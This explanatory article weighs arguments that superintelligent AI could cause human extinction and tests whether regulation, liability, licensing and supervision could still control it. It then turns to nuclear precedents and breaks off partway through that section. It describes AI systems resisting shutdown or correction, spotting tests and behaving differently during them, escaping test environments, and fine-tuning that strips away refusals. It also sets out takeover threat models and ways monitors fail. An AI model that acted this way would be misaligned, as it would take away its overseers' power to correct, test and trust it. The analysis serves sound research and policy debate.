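# Existential risk from superintelligent AI, and whether such AI could be governed like ordinary technologies

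## The claim, its terms and its origins

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, from running a laboratory to winning a negotiation. Nobody has built it yet. Many AI researchers, and a growing number of campaigners, think that building it could lead to human extinction, and that the laws and institutions that keep aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants tolerably safe would fail to make it safe. Critics reply that this misjudges both what AI is and how technologies come into use.

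An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This includes a world in which people survive but can never again decide their own affairs. Some writers use the term more broadly, such as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), who in *ASI existential risk* also uses it as shorthand for events that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but not everyone, because war and collapsing infrastructure could turn such an event into an existential catastrophe.

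The governance of a technology is everything a society uses to steer it and correct its failures. It includes laws, licences, inspections, lawsuits and technical standards, as well as ordinary management inside companies, such as audits, access rules and a boss who can stop a project.

Two claims about superintelligence are often made together. The governance claim is that the regulatory and managerial methods people use for other technologies would not work on superintelligence. The labour claim is that superintelligence would leave human intelligence with little or no economic value. The two claims rest on different premises, and either could be true without the other.

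### The argument, premise by premise

The governance claim is the conclusion of a longer argument. Authors stress different parts of it, but the whole runs roughly like this:

1. AI can far exceed human ability. Nothing known puts the ceiling near the level of the best humans.
2. People may build such AI soon, perhaps within years.
3. Its aims may differ from ours, because developers lack a reliable way to give an AI system the aims they intend.
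4. It could resist correction. A system able to foresee that people will stop or alter it may also be able to prevent them.
5. Failure could be final, leaving nobody in a position to learn from it.
6. So methods that rely on testing a product, punishing those responsible and repairing the damage do not suffice.

The second premise is less important to the argument than its prominence in the debate suggests. If superintelligence were sixty years off, the other premises could still hold when it arrived. Timing determines how urgent the matter is and how long institutions have to prepare.

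The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, makes the most pessimistic version of the argument. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

MIRI bases its case for the first premise partly on hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than evolving a larger brain. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that went from knowing nothing to beating any human in three days, and argues that an AI that can improve AI could set off a feedback loop. It also asserts that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outstrips people at that task almost at once. When MIRI's text appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The Problem*, a commenter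 objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and code, and that Go was a cherry-picked case. Someone defending the text's main point conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The premise could still be true, since AI can have a ceiling above human level without suddenly jumping past that level, but the concession removes a reason to expect such a jump.

The third premise concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a huge network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing in its aims directly. MIRI argues that many different internal aims could produce the same good scores, and draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for reproductive success, but humans ended up with stand-ins for that goal, such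 as a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped tracking good nutrition once people could invent junk food. MIRI divides the problem into choosing a goal that is safe to pursue without limit (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment), and regards the latter as more fundamental. The analogy makes a mismatch between intended and actual aims plausible, but it is weaker support for near-certainty because it is a single case, and MIRI itself grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

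On this account, an AI system could resist correction without having a survival instinct. Whatever its objective, it will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so a sufficiently good planner would treat the off switch as an obstacle. MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which constantly changes its tactics but never its goal. However, Stockfish's programmers gave it that goal explicitly, so the example shows how a competent planner behaves once its goal is fixed, not whether training produces systems with such fixed goals. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks require such goals and that companies want AI for exactly those tasks.

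Why would the result be lethal, and not merely inconvenient? MIRI gives three reasons:

- People depend on air, water, sunlight and food, all of which are matter or energy that a system could put to other uses.
- People could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which makes them a threat worth removing.
- Even a system that had nothing to fear from people could make the Earth uninhabitable through the waste and heat of its own construction.

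To assess whether a superintelligent AI could prevail, MIRI suggests imagining it as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, fitting about two hundred years of thought into every week. MIRI admits that physical experiments would slow such a nation down, but expects good planning and small, fast machinery to avoid much of the delay.

Some readers sympathetic to MIRI disagree with it on the fifth premise. The institute holds that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a system too weak to take over behaves under different conditions from one strong enough to do so. Critics in the LessWrong discussion asked whether this still holds if AI improves gradually. A defender of MIRI's view compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly it grows, experience with the harmless baby has to carry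 over, without a rehearsal, to the adult that can burn the city down. The reply was that every test happens under conditions somewhat unlike the real ones, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so one has to say which difference matters.

The two sides came close to agreeing that the finality premise, that there is only one chance to get it right, depends on the premises about AI's aims and resistance. If a system works against its overseers and can tell when it is weak, its good behaviour in tests is little evidence of what it will do when strong. If it does not, experience with weaker systems is real evidence. Anyone who rejects the premises about aims and resistance therefore has much less reason to fear that a single failure would be fatal.

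Nielsen argues for existential risk without relying on either. He considers an AI that does exactly what its user asks, where the user belongs to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin in the 1990s in the hope of bringing on the apocalypse. An obedient superintelligence could design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Developers can train a system to refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen accepts that humanity's usual habit of permitting inventions and fixing problems as they appear has worked thousands of times. He worries that some discovery may be cheap, easy to use and able to kill most people before anyone develops a fix. In this version of the argument, the people using the AI are the ones to be governed, so the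 police and the courts still have a role, though threats of punishment do little to deter people who want the world to end.

### What the labour claim needs

The labour claim shares the first premise but does not need most of the others. A perfectly obedient superintelligence, aligned with its owners and easy to switch off, could still do the work of every accountant and engineer. The claim therefore does not depend on the AI having different aims or resisting control, or on the outcome being final. It does require that the machines be cheap and plentiful enough to displace people, and that buyers not care much whether a human did the work. Campaigners distinguished the two subjects early. An article on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with large technological risks, described unemployment and a difficult economic transition as "fairly separate" from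 the problem of controlling superintelligence.

A common reassurance about both claims is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. MIRI answers that the principle breaks down when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker than by trading. After the automobile arrived, people did not go on trading with horses, and sent the surplus to the glue factory. The horses' work had lost its value, and they had no say in what happened to them. The labour claim predicts only that human work will lose its value.

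### From a 1965 paper to the front pages

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the core idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later argument is about that condition.

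Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expanded the proviso into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. One of its central ideas is that a system can be extremely capable in pursuit of any goal ("Intelligence and motivation are in a sense orthogonal", as quoted in MIRI's reading guide). Another is that systems with very different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. These two ideas underlie the third and fourth premises.

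In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

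The subject returned to the front pages in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the 8th that he was leaving Anthropic, a leading AI company. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

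People still in the industry then agreed with him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Tom Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

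The White House and some critics of the industry questioned the motives behind the warnings, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). Nielsen had already called explanations based on self-interest "too glib", since many worried people had given up fortunes and unworried people also want to stay alive. The September statements are good evidence that the fear inside the companies is sincere and fairly common, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because the people who replied to a viral post are not a representative sample.

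### Where AI stands, and who disagrees about what

AI capability in December 2026 is high and rising fast. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites this proof alongside figures from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Computers can check proofs and programs, but the definition of superintelligence also covers fields where no such check exists.

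The main rival to the extinction argument is the normal-technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning an input to many activities that prompts further inventions, as electricity was. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, because diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and society) depends on how fast organisations can change. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and sector-by-sector regulation. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this must give AI power over people, and they find the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They present their position as a worldview and a median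 forecast, and attach no probabilities to it.

Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, breaks the opposing view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very soon after. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The best sceptical arguments he knows of show at most that the changes will be slower and less extreme than believers expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. He adds that the sceptics' forecasts have been less accurate. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

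This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and someone who expects it in 2028 may agree on every premise except the second. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, but Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is only partly about pace. They compare AI with people who are using AI, and expect such people to keep up in most tasks that matter. If they are right, the capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and those overseeing it, stays small however many years pass. If they are wrong, people will still face a system they cannot match, though a slow arrival would give them more time to prepare. One of the critics on LessWrong guessed that three years of roughly human-level AI before anything stronger would make a takeover about a third as likely.

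## What regulation and management assume, and which assumptions superintelligence would break

Regulators are routinely less able than the companies they regulate. An aviation inspector, for example, does not have to fly better than the pilots or design a better wing than Boeing. A capability gap therefore does not by itself show that regulation would fail. The claim that a superintelligence could not be governed like ordinary technologies is right only if the usual regulatory and management tools depend on facts about aircraft, drugs and employees that are not true of a superintelligence.

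An assumption can fail in two ways. It breaks if no amount of money, staff or care would restore it. It is strained if the regulatory instrument that relies on it still works but costs more or covers fewer kinds of harm. Great capability alone mostly strains assumptions. They usually break only if the system also works against its overseers or a failure leaves nobody to correct it.

### The instruments one by one

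Testing a product before it goes on sale is useful only if the product will behave in use as it did in the test. That does not always hold even for ordinary AI. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, trace the failure to one input, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis and so revealed part of what the tool was supposed to predict. Better auditing would catch that kind of mistake.

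A product that behaves differently because it is being tested is a harder problem, though not a new one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the laboratory test and cut emissions during it, and the scheme was exposed after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. People planned that one deception in advance, whereas an AI system might work out for itself when to behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which proposes warning levels for policymakers, lists strategic changes of behaviour to evade evaluation among the signs to watch for.

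Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems earn trust in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This works well for a system that misunderstands instructions, but one that understands them and knows it is being tested could pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. So testing fails only if the system has aims its makers did not intend, can tell a test from real use, and has internals that nobody can read well enough to detect the deception. Greater capability makes the second condition likely but does not establish the other two.

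Standards and inspection assume that someone can specify in advance what a safe product looks like, and that an inspector can recognise an unsafe one. The method has a good record. American steamboat operators and meatpackers cut corners on safety in the nineteenth century because other people bore the consequences, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account such races end once regulation makes companies bear the consequences themselves. Much of what matters about an AI system can be inspected in the same way: who has access to it, whether anyone keeps logs, and whether the off switch works. Inspectors can check these things without following the system's reasoning. Applying a standard for the reasoning itself would require them to follow it, and the standard's writers would not know what a much cleverer planner might think of. Superintelligence would therefore severely weaken standards for reasoning,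 while rules about the system's surroundings would hold up better.

Liability assumes that harm can be traced to its cause, that the defendant has something to lose, and that a court will still be there to hear the case. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out that negligence law presumes a chain of human causation, which becomes hard to follow when a system acts in ways nobody predicted. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making advanced systems "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Chesterman argues that this could widen the gap in accountability, since a carmaker could then direct victims to a car that owns nothing. He would instead keep people liable, with strict duties of oversight, traceable code and compulsory financial security. These duties bind the owner regardless of how the machine reached its decision, so they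 would also work for a very capable machine, provided that somebody can pay for the damage.

The assumption breaks at that proviso. A company worth a trillion dollars can lose at most a trillion, even if its product does a hundred trillion dollars' worth of damage. The threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent beyond that limit, and after an extinction there would be no court. Insurance normally helps by charging the careless more, but insurers set prices from past losses. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that car insurers have records of similar accidents, and that nobody has such records for AI catastrophe. They make this point against people who quote probabilities of doom, but it is an equally strong objection to hoping that an insurance market will price the risk.

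Licensing assumes that the authorities know who is carrying on the activity and can make them stop. It has worked on some AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. They object to licensing the development of powerful models for familiar reasons: the knowledge is widespread, costs keep falling, bad actors ignore licences, and states would have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree. These problems strain licensing, but none involves a superintelligence outwitting anybody, because a licence to build binds people before the system exists. Withdrawing the licence of a system that is already running, however, assumes that someone can switch it off.

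Managers supervise staff on the assumption that they can judge the work, and that an employee has wages, a reputation or liberty to lose. A superintelligence would have no career to protect. Its managers could, however, do things no employer can do to people, such as copy it, test the copies a thousand times and alter its internals, though these powers would help little if the system could get round them. Judging the work would be harder. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a person had to approve every action, that person would end up approving them without scrutiny, or the business would lose out to a less careful competitor.

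The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which compares supervising AI to security at an intelligence service. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Access rules cannot stop disloyal employees from misusing the access they need to do their jobs. Supervision therefore depends on alignment more than the other instruments do.

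### Failures that nobody can learn from

Many safety rules began as responses to accidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Learning from accidents assumes that people survive them with working institutions, and that smaller failures come first and resemble the larger ones.

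Much depends on the first of these, because even a small yearly risk of unrecoverable failure adds up over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 2% a year. The chance of avoiding such a failure for 25 years is then 0.98^25, or about 60%. It falls to 36% over 50 years and 13% over a century. For a 99% chance of getting through 25 years, people would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.04%, a fiftieth of the original.

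Recoverable accidents can lower the annual risk of an unrecoverable failure, because engineers can learn from them. If the annual risk stayed at 2%, an unrecoverable failure would eventually be certain. If each year's lesser failures taught engineers enough to cut the following year's risk by a tenth, the risk would run 2%, 1.8%, 1.62% and so on. The chance of getting through 25 years without an unrecoverable failure would then be about 83%, and the chance of never having one would be about 82%, since the later risks add very little.

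A record without disasters is much weaker evidence of safety than a falling rate of disasters. The chance of going 25 years without a disaster is 60% if the yearly risk is 2%, and 97.5% if it is 0.1%. Such a record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6.

One assumption is that smaller failures would come before a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think the events of 2026 support it. Agents that slipped their restrictions became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence that warnings can precede disaster, but better systems would also be better at hiding. A drop in reported incidents could then mean either better control or better concealment, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

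This arithmetic doesn't apply to MIRI's "first critical try". People run that risk only once, so it has no yearly rate to lower, and they have to do all their learning beforehand.

### Rules that come too late or too early

Even where people do learn, legislators need time to turn the lesson into a rule, a lag that writers on regulation call the pacing problem. If METR's recent doubling rate for software tasks continued, a statute that took two years from first draft to enforcement would apply to systems able to handle tasks 64 to 256 times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

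Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the best reason to think that this matters less than it seems. They argue that harm comes mainly from the use of AI, not its invention. They expect AI to spread slowly, and most slowly in dangerous fields, where bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration already supervise new devices. Slow adoption would give regulators time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have still been slow with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

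In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a further concession, saying they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, before widespread use. Slow adoption gives no extra time to deal with a system that can do damage while its developer is still testing it. It may still be possible to write rules that do not become outdated with each new model, such as a duty to isolate systems under test and report any that get out.

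In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which drafting rules faster would not solve. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control has reached this late stage and is stuck with technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious and enormous costs. They also worry that laws written at the early stage may fix categories that soon stop making sense. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk", for example, treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that makes decisions about people.

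Superintelligence would make both halves of the dilemma worse. Early on, regulators would lack knowledge about systems that may behave unlike any that exist. Later, the usual obstacle to correcting a technology is cost, which a determined government can pay, but spending would not help if the system could prevent its own correction.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for anything beyond the advanced but controllable AI they describe, except through measures that would help in any case. Once that AI arrives, they say, people will be better placed to prepare for whatever follows. Waiting is a reasonable response to the first half of the dilemma as long as the second half makes correction harder but not impossible. The AI Futures Project replies with cases where an earlier generation's delay made a problem harder to fix, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. In those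 cases, however, people still had the means to correct the problem.

### An overseer who does not know what to ask

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on your behalf and knows more than you do, as a surgeon or a fund manager does. The standard remedies, such as audits, disclosure and whistleblower protection, mostly work by reducing the agent's information advantage.

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that AI may add another kind of advantage. He considers AI from three perspectives. The first treats it as a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, which raises output, disrupts the lives of people who depended on the old methods, and has peaceful and military uses so intertwined that arms control is difficult. The second treats it as an information technology, which changes who can monitor whom. The telegraph, for example, reduced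 the independence of ambassadors and ship captains because it let their superiors reach them. Information products also cost a lot to make but little to copy, which favours a few large firms.

Dafoe's third lens treats AI as an intelligence technology, meaning anything that improves cognitive problem-solving. Examples include an abacus, markets, bureaucracies, a monarch's chief adviser and an army's general staff. An abacus does nothing without a user, but advisers and general staffs behave more like agents with goals, and the people they serve have often had trouble controlling them.

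The first two lenses show AI as hard to govern in familiar ways. The third leads towards the governance claim, because if the agent is vastly more intelligent than the principal, and not merely better informed, the principal "may not even know what questions to ask", or may lack the concepts to make sense of the problem. For example, an auditor who can demand every document still has to notice which one is odd. Dafoe does not conclude that the case is hopeless. AI researchers were doing nearly all the work on it, and Dafoe thinks they would benefit from what social scientists know about designing institutions.

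In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and work out what follows for policy, without tying the answer to one political creed. They start from the emphasis, X, that a person thinks governments should now give to some goal, such as economic equality. They then ask how special circumstances, Y, should change that emphasis, and write the result as f_Y(X). For international cooperation, a nationalist and an internationalist begin with different values of X. If f adds something to both, they will still disagree, but each should move in the same direction. The approach is called a "vector field" because it can be pictured as an arrow at every political starting point.

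The special circumstances include machines that could replace almost all human labour, a risk of extinction that is plausibly not very small, a race in which developers skimp on safety, and the possible discovery of a cheap doomsday device. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that these circumstances give extra weight to safety research and global coordination.

The method's policy recommendations do not all point in the same direction, though. Anyone who wants people alive today to enjoy the benefits of superintelligence, perhaps including far longer lives, has a reason to hurry. The method could also favour a path on which one actor gains a large enough lead to stabilise the world in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such concentration of power as a danger in itself, because it creates a single point of failure. The method is useful for working out which policies to favour if the special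 circumstances arise, but it gives no reason to believe that they will, and favouring those policies has drawbacks if they do not.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether institutions could still function in those circumstances. Rost argues that political theorists have tacitly assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence in a limited public office, such as one that checks compliance with a treaty. People keep the power to override it and must renew its mandate regularly, and the system at least tries to do its job. The arrangement has to meet six requirements, drawn largely from what people already expect of unelected bodies like central banks.

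| Requirement | What it means | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest and override the authority, so it holds no uncontrolled power over them | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level able to do the job, and its scope does not creep | Structural failure; better design might help |
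| Institutional resilience | If the authority fails, the rest of the system carries on | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Accountability | The authority discloses, explains itself and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress; disputed |

The argument about legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that someone hides and reasoning that people cannot follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the workings secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help if a superintelligence governed well because it thought in ways that no person can. Rost concedes that legitimacy would become a technical problem if the difficulty turned out to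 be only secrecy or poor tools.

Non-domination fails for a simpler reason. A ruler whom nobody can overrule dominates people, even if that ruler is benevolent. A superintelligence would dominate people because it is so much more capable than they are, so reforming an office or a rule would not end the domination.

Rost's account of how safeguards fail together is more useful for the governance claim. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else, so the other checks still work when one is weak. If three independent checks each miss a serious fault one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if each relies on the same ability to understand what the system is doing, a fault that defeats one will tend to defeat them all, and the chance that all three miss it rises towards one in ten. Rost argues that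 transparency, answerability and sanctions all rely on that ability.

Some of Rost's analysis does not apply to the claim that people could govern a superintelligent AI. It concerns an AI that governs people, so its conclusions about legitimacy and subsidiarity matter only if someone gives an AI authority. Its conclusion about resilience depends partly on assuming a single system, and might not hold for several systems that check one another.

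The discussion of corrigibility applies directly. Rost sees three ways in which a superintelligence could remain open to correction:

- It might genuinely value being correctable, which restates the alignment problem.
- Its design might make escape impossible however clever it is, which nobody has demonstrated.
- It might lack the ability to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable.

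Rost leaves open a fourth, that the system might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

### Intelligence without power

The third of those ways is a contradiction only if a more able AI must also have the means to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it must. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who are using it, since a better AI makes those people more able too.

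Narayanan and Kapoor see loss of control as happening in two steps. Capable systems acquire power, and powerful systems then act against people. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about alignment and would instead try to keep capable systems from acquiring power.

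AI as Normal Technology takes its safeguards mostly from engineering and computer security. Least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires. Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI to watch AI that is more capable but less trustworthy. Many of these limits lie outside the system, and the paper argues that the system therefore could not overcome them simply by improving its own design.

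The comparison with humans equipped with tools is right for many tasks, but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. Evidence could settle both predictions, unlike many claims in this debate.

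The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the ceiling on ability should lie at the human level, when the best human performance keeps rising. To answer the charge that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, it uses a spoof paper that argues, by similar reasoning, that no machine can be larger than a human because size is hard to define. Jumbo jets are larger than humans despite that difficulty. The spoof does not refute the point that tools extend what people can do. A person with a jumbo jet can go wherever the jet goes, as long as the person is still flying it.

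The principle of least privilege, giving a system only the access its job requires, limits an AI's power only as far as people limit the jobs they assign it. A system that reads X-rays needs the images and somewhere to write its report. One that runs a company's research or defends a national power grid needs money, passwords and authority to act quickly, and people following the principle would give it all three.

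Competition pushes organizations to give AI systems bigger tasks. According to Dafoe, when something valuable, such as safety, trades off against competitive advantage, rivals come under pressure to give it up. A firm that keeps a person in charge of each decision may lose to one that does not. Rost adds that power can shift to AI systems without any foul play. A legislature may give a system another task because it has performed well. Or a system may overstep its authority in a crisis that calls for quick action, and people approve afterwards.

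Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the temptation to let AI run tasks from end to end. They expect regulation and the poor commercial prospects of badly controlled AI to curb it. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the less careful Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit dropped out. They think the companies' safety records partly explain this.

But a car crash is easy to see and easy to blame on somebody, and they concede that the market did much worse with social media. The commercial check also weakens as systems improve, because a company has no business reason to hold back a system that makes few visible mistakes, whatever it might do in a rare but important case. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, though the AI Futures Project expects armed forces to be among the most important adopters, along with governments and the AI companies themselves.

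Kapoor and Narayanan have become less confident that AI is easy to control. In 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they said they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively. A year later they said that controlling AI agents was not a solved problem, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that existing methods would have prevented the best-known incident of that summer, and that extra money is better spent on control than on alignment. If they are right, the objection holds up fairly well as a claim about engineering, at least for systems near today's level. But it has already failed once as a forecast of what companies under pressure will do.

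### Whether corporations are a precedent

Large corporations and government ministries already know more and can do more than any individual. Governments can still regulate oil companies, so unequal ability alone does not make control impossible.

Dafoe takes the comparison seriously but draws a less optimistic lesson from it. Controlling corporations, armies and political parties is itself an unsolved problem, and the patchwork of existing solutions occasionally fails, sometimes catastrophically. Enron, an American energy company, misrepresented its finances through complex accounting, and its accounting firm, Andersen, colluded. President Kennedy struggled with his own Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban missile crisis. The patchwork looks tolerable partly because the world recovered from these failures.

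Even this much control depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. Corporations consist of people, as Chesterman points out, and investigators can trace decisions back to them. Employees can leak information or refuse orders, and directors can go to prison. A company's plans advance only as fast as people can meet to discuss them, and they exist in documents that outsiders can read.

The Roman dictatorship is an older precedent with similar limits. The Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage was limited, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing.

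The state that regulates a corporation is also a large organisation, with its own lawyers, accountants and police. Its abilities are comparable to the corporation's, and it acts for individuals who could not regulate the corporation alone. So corporate regulation is not really an example of the weak governing the strong.

Little of this would carry over to superintelligence automatically. Thousands of copies of one model might not include a single whistleblower. People could try to recreate one condition, the rough parity between overseer and overseen, by giving regulators their own AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to have reliable systems watch more capable ones is a step in that direction. The watching AI would have to be capable enough to understand what it saw and independent enough not to side with the AI it was watching. Andersen's accountants understood Enron's books well enough,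 but they weren't independent enough of Enron.

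## How earlier dangerous technologies came under control

Governments and scientists have brought several dangerous technologies under fairly good control, usually after people had died. Each time they relied on a feature of the technology, such as a scarce material, a site too big to hide, slow production, or accidents small enough that survivors could fix the fault. How far this history applies to superintelligent AI depends on which of those features AI shares.

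### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), describes how pessimistic American officials were by the 1960s about limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

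The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Together they offered countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired a bomb, but only ten have done so, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

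Nuclear weapons were much easier for diplomats to control because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that the simpler type of bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that separating it accounted for about 60% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak employed one in every thousand Americans. Few governments could afford such a project, and it would have been hard to hide. The alternative, plutonium, requires a nuclear reactor.

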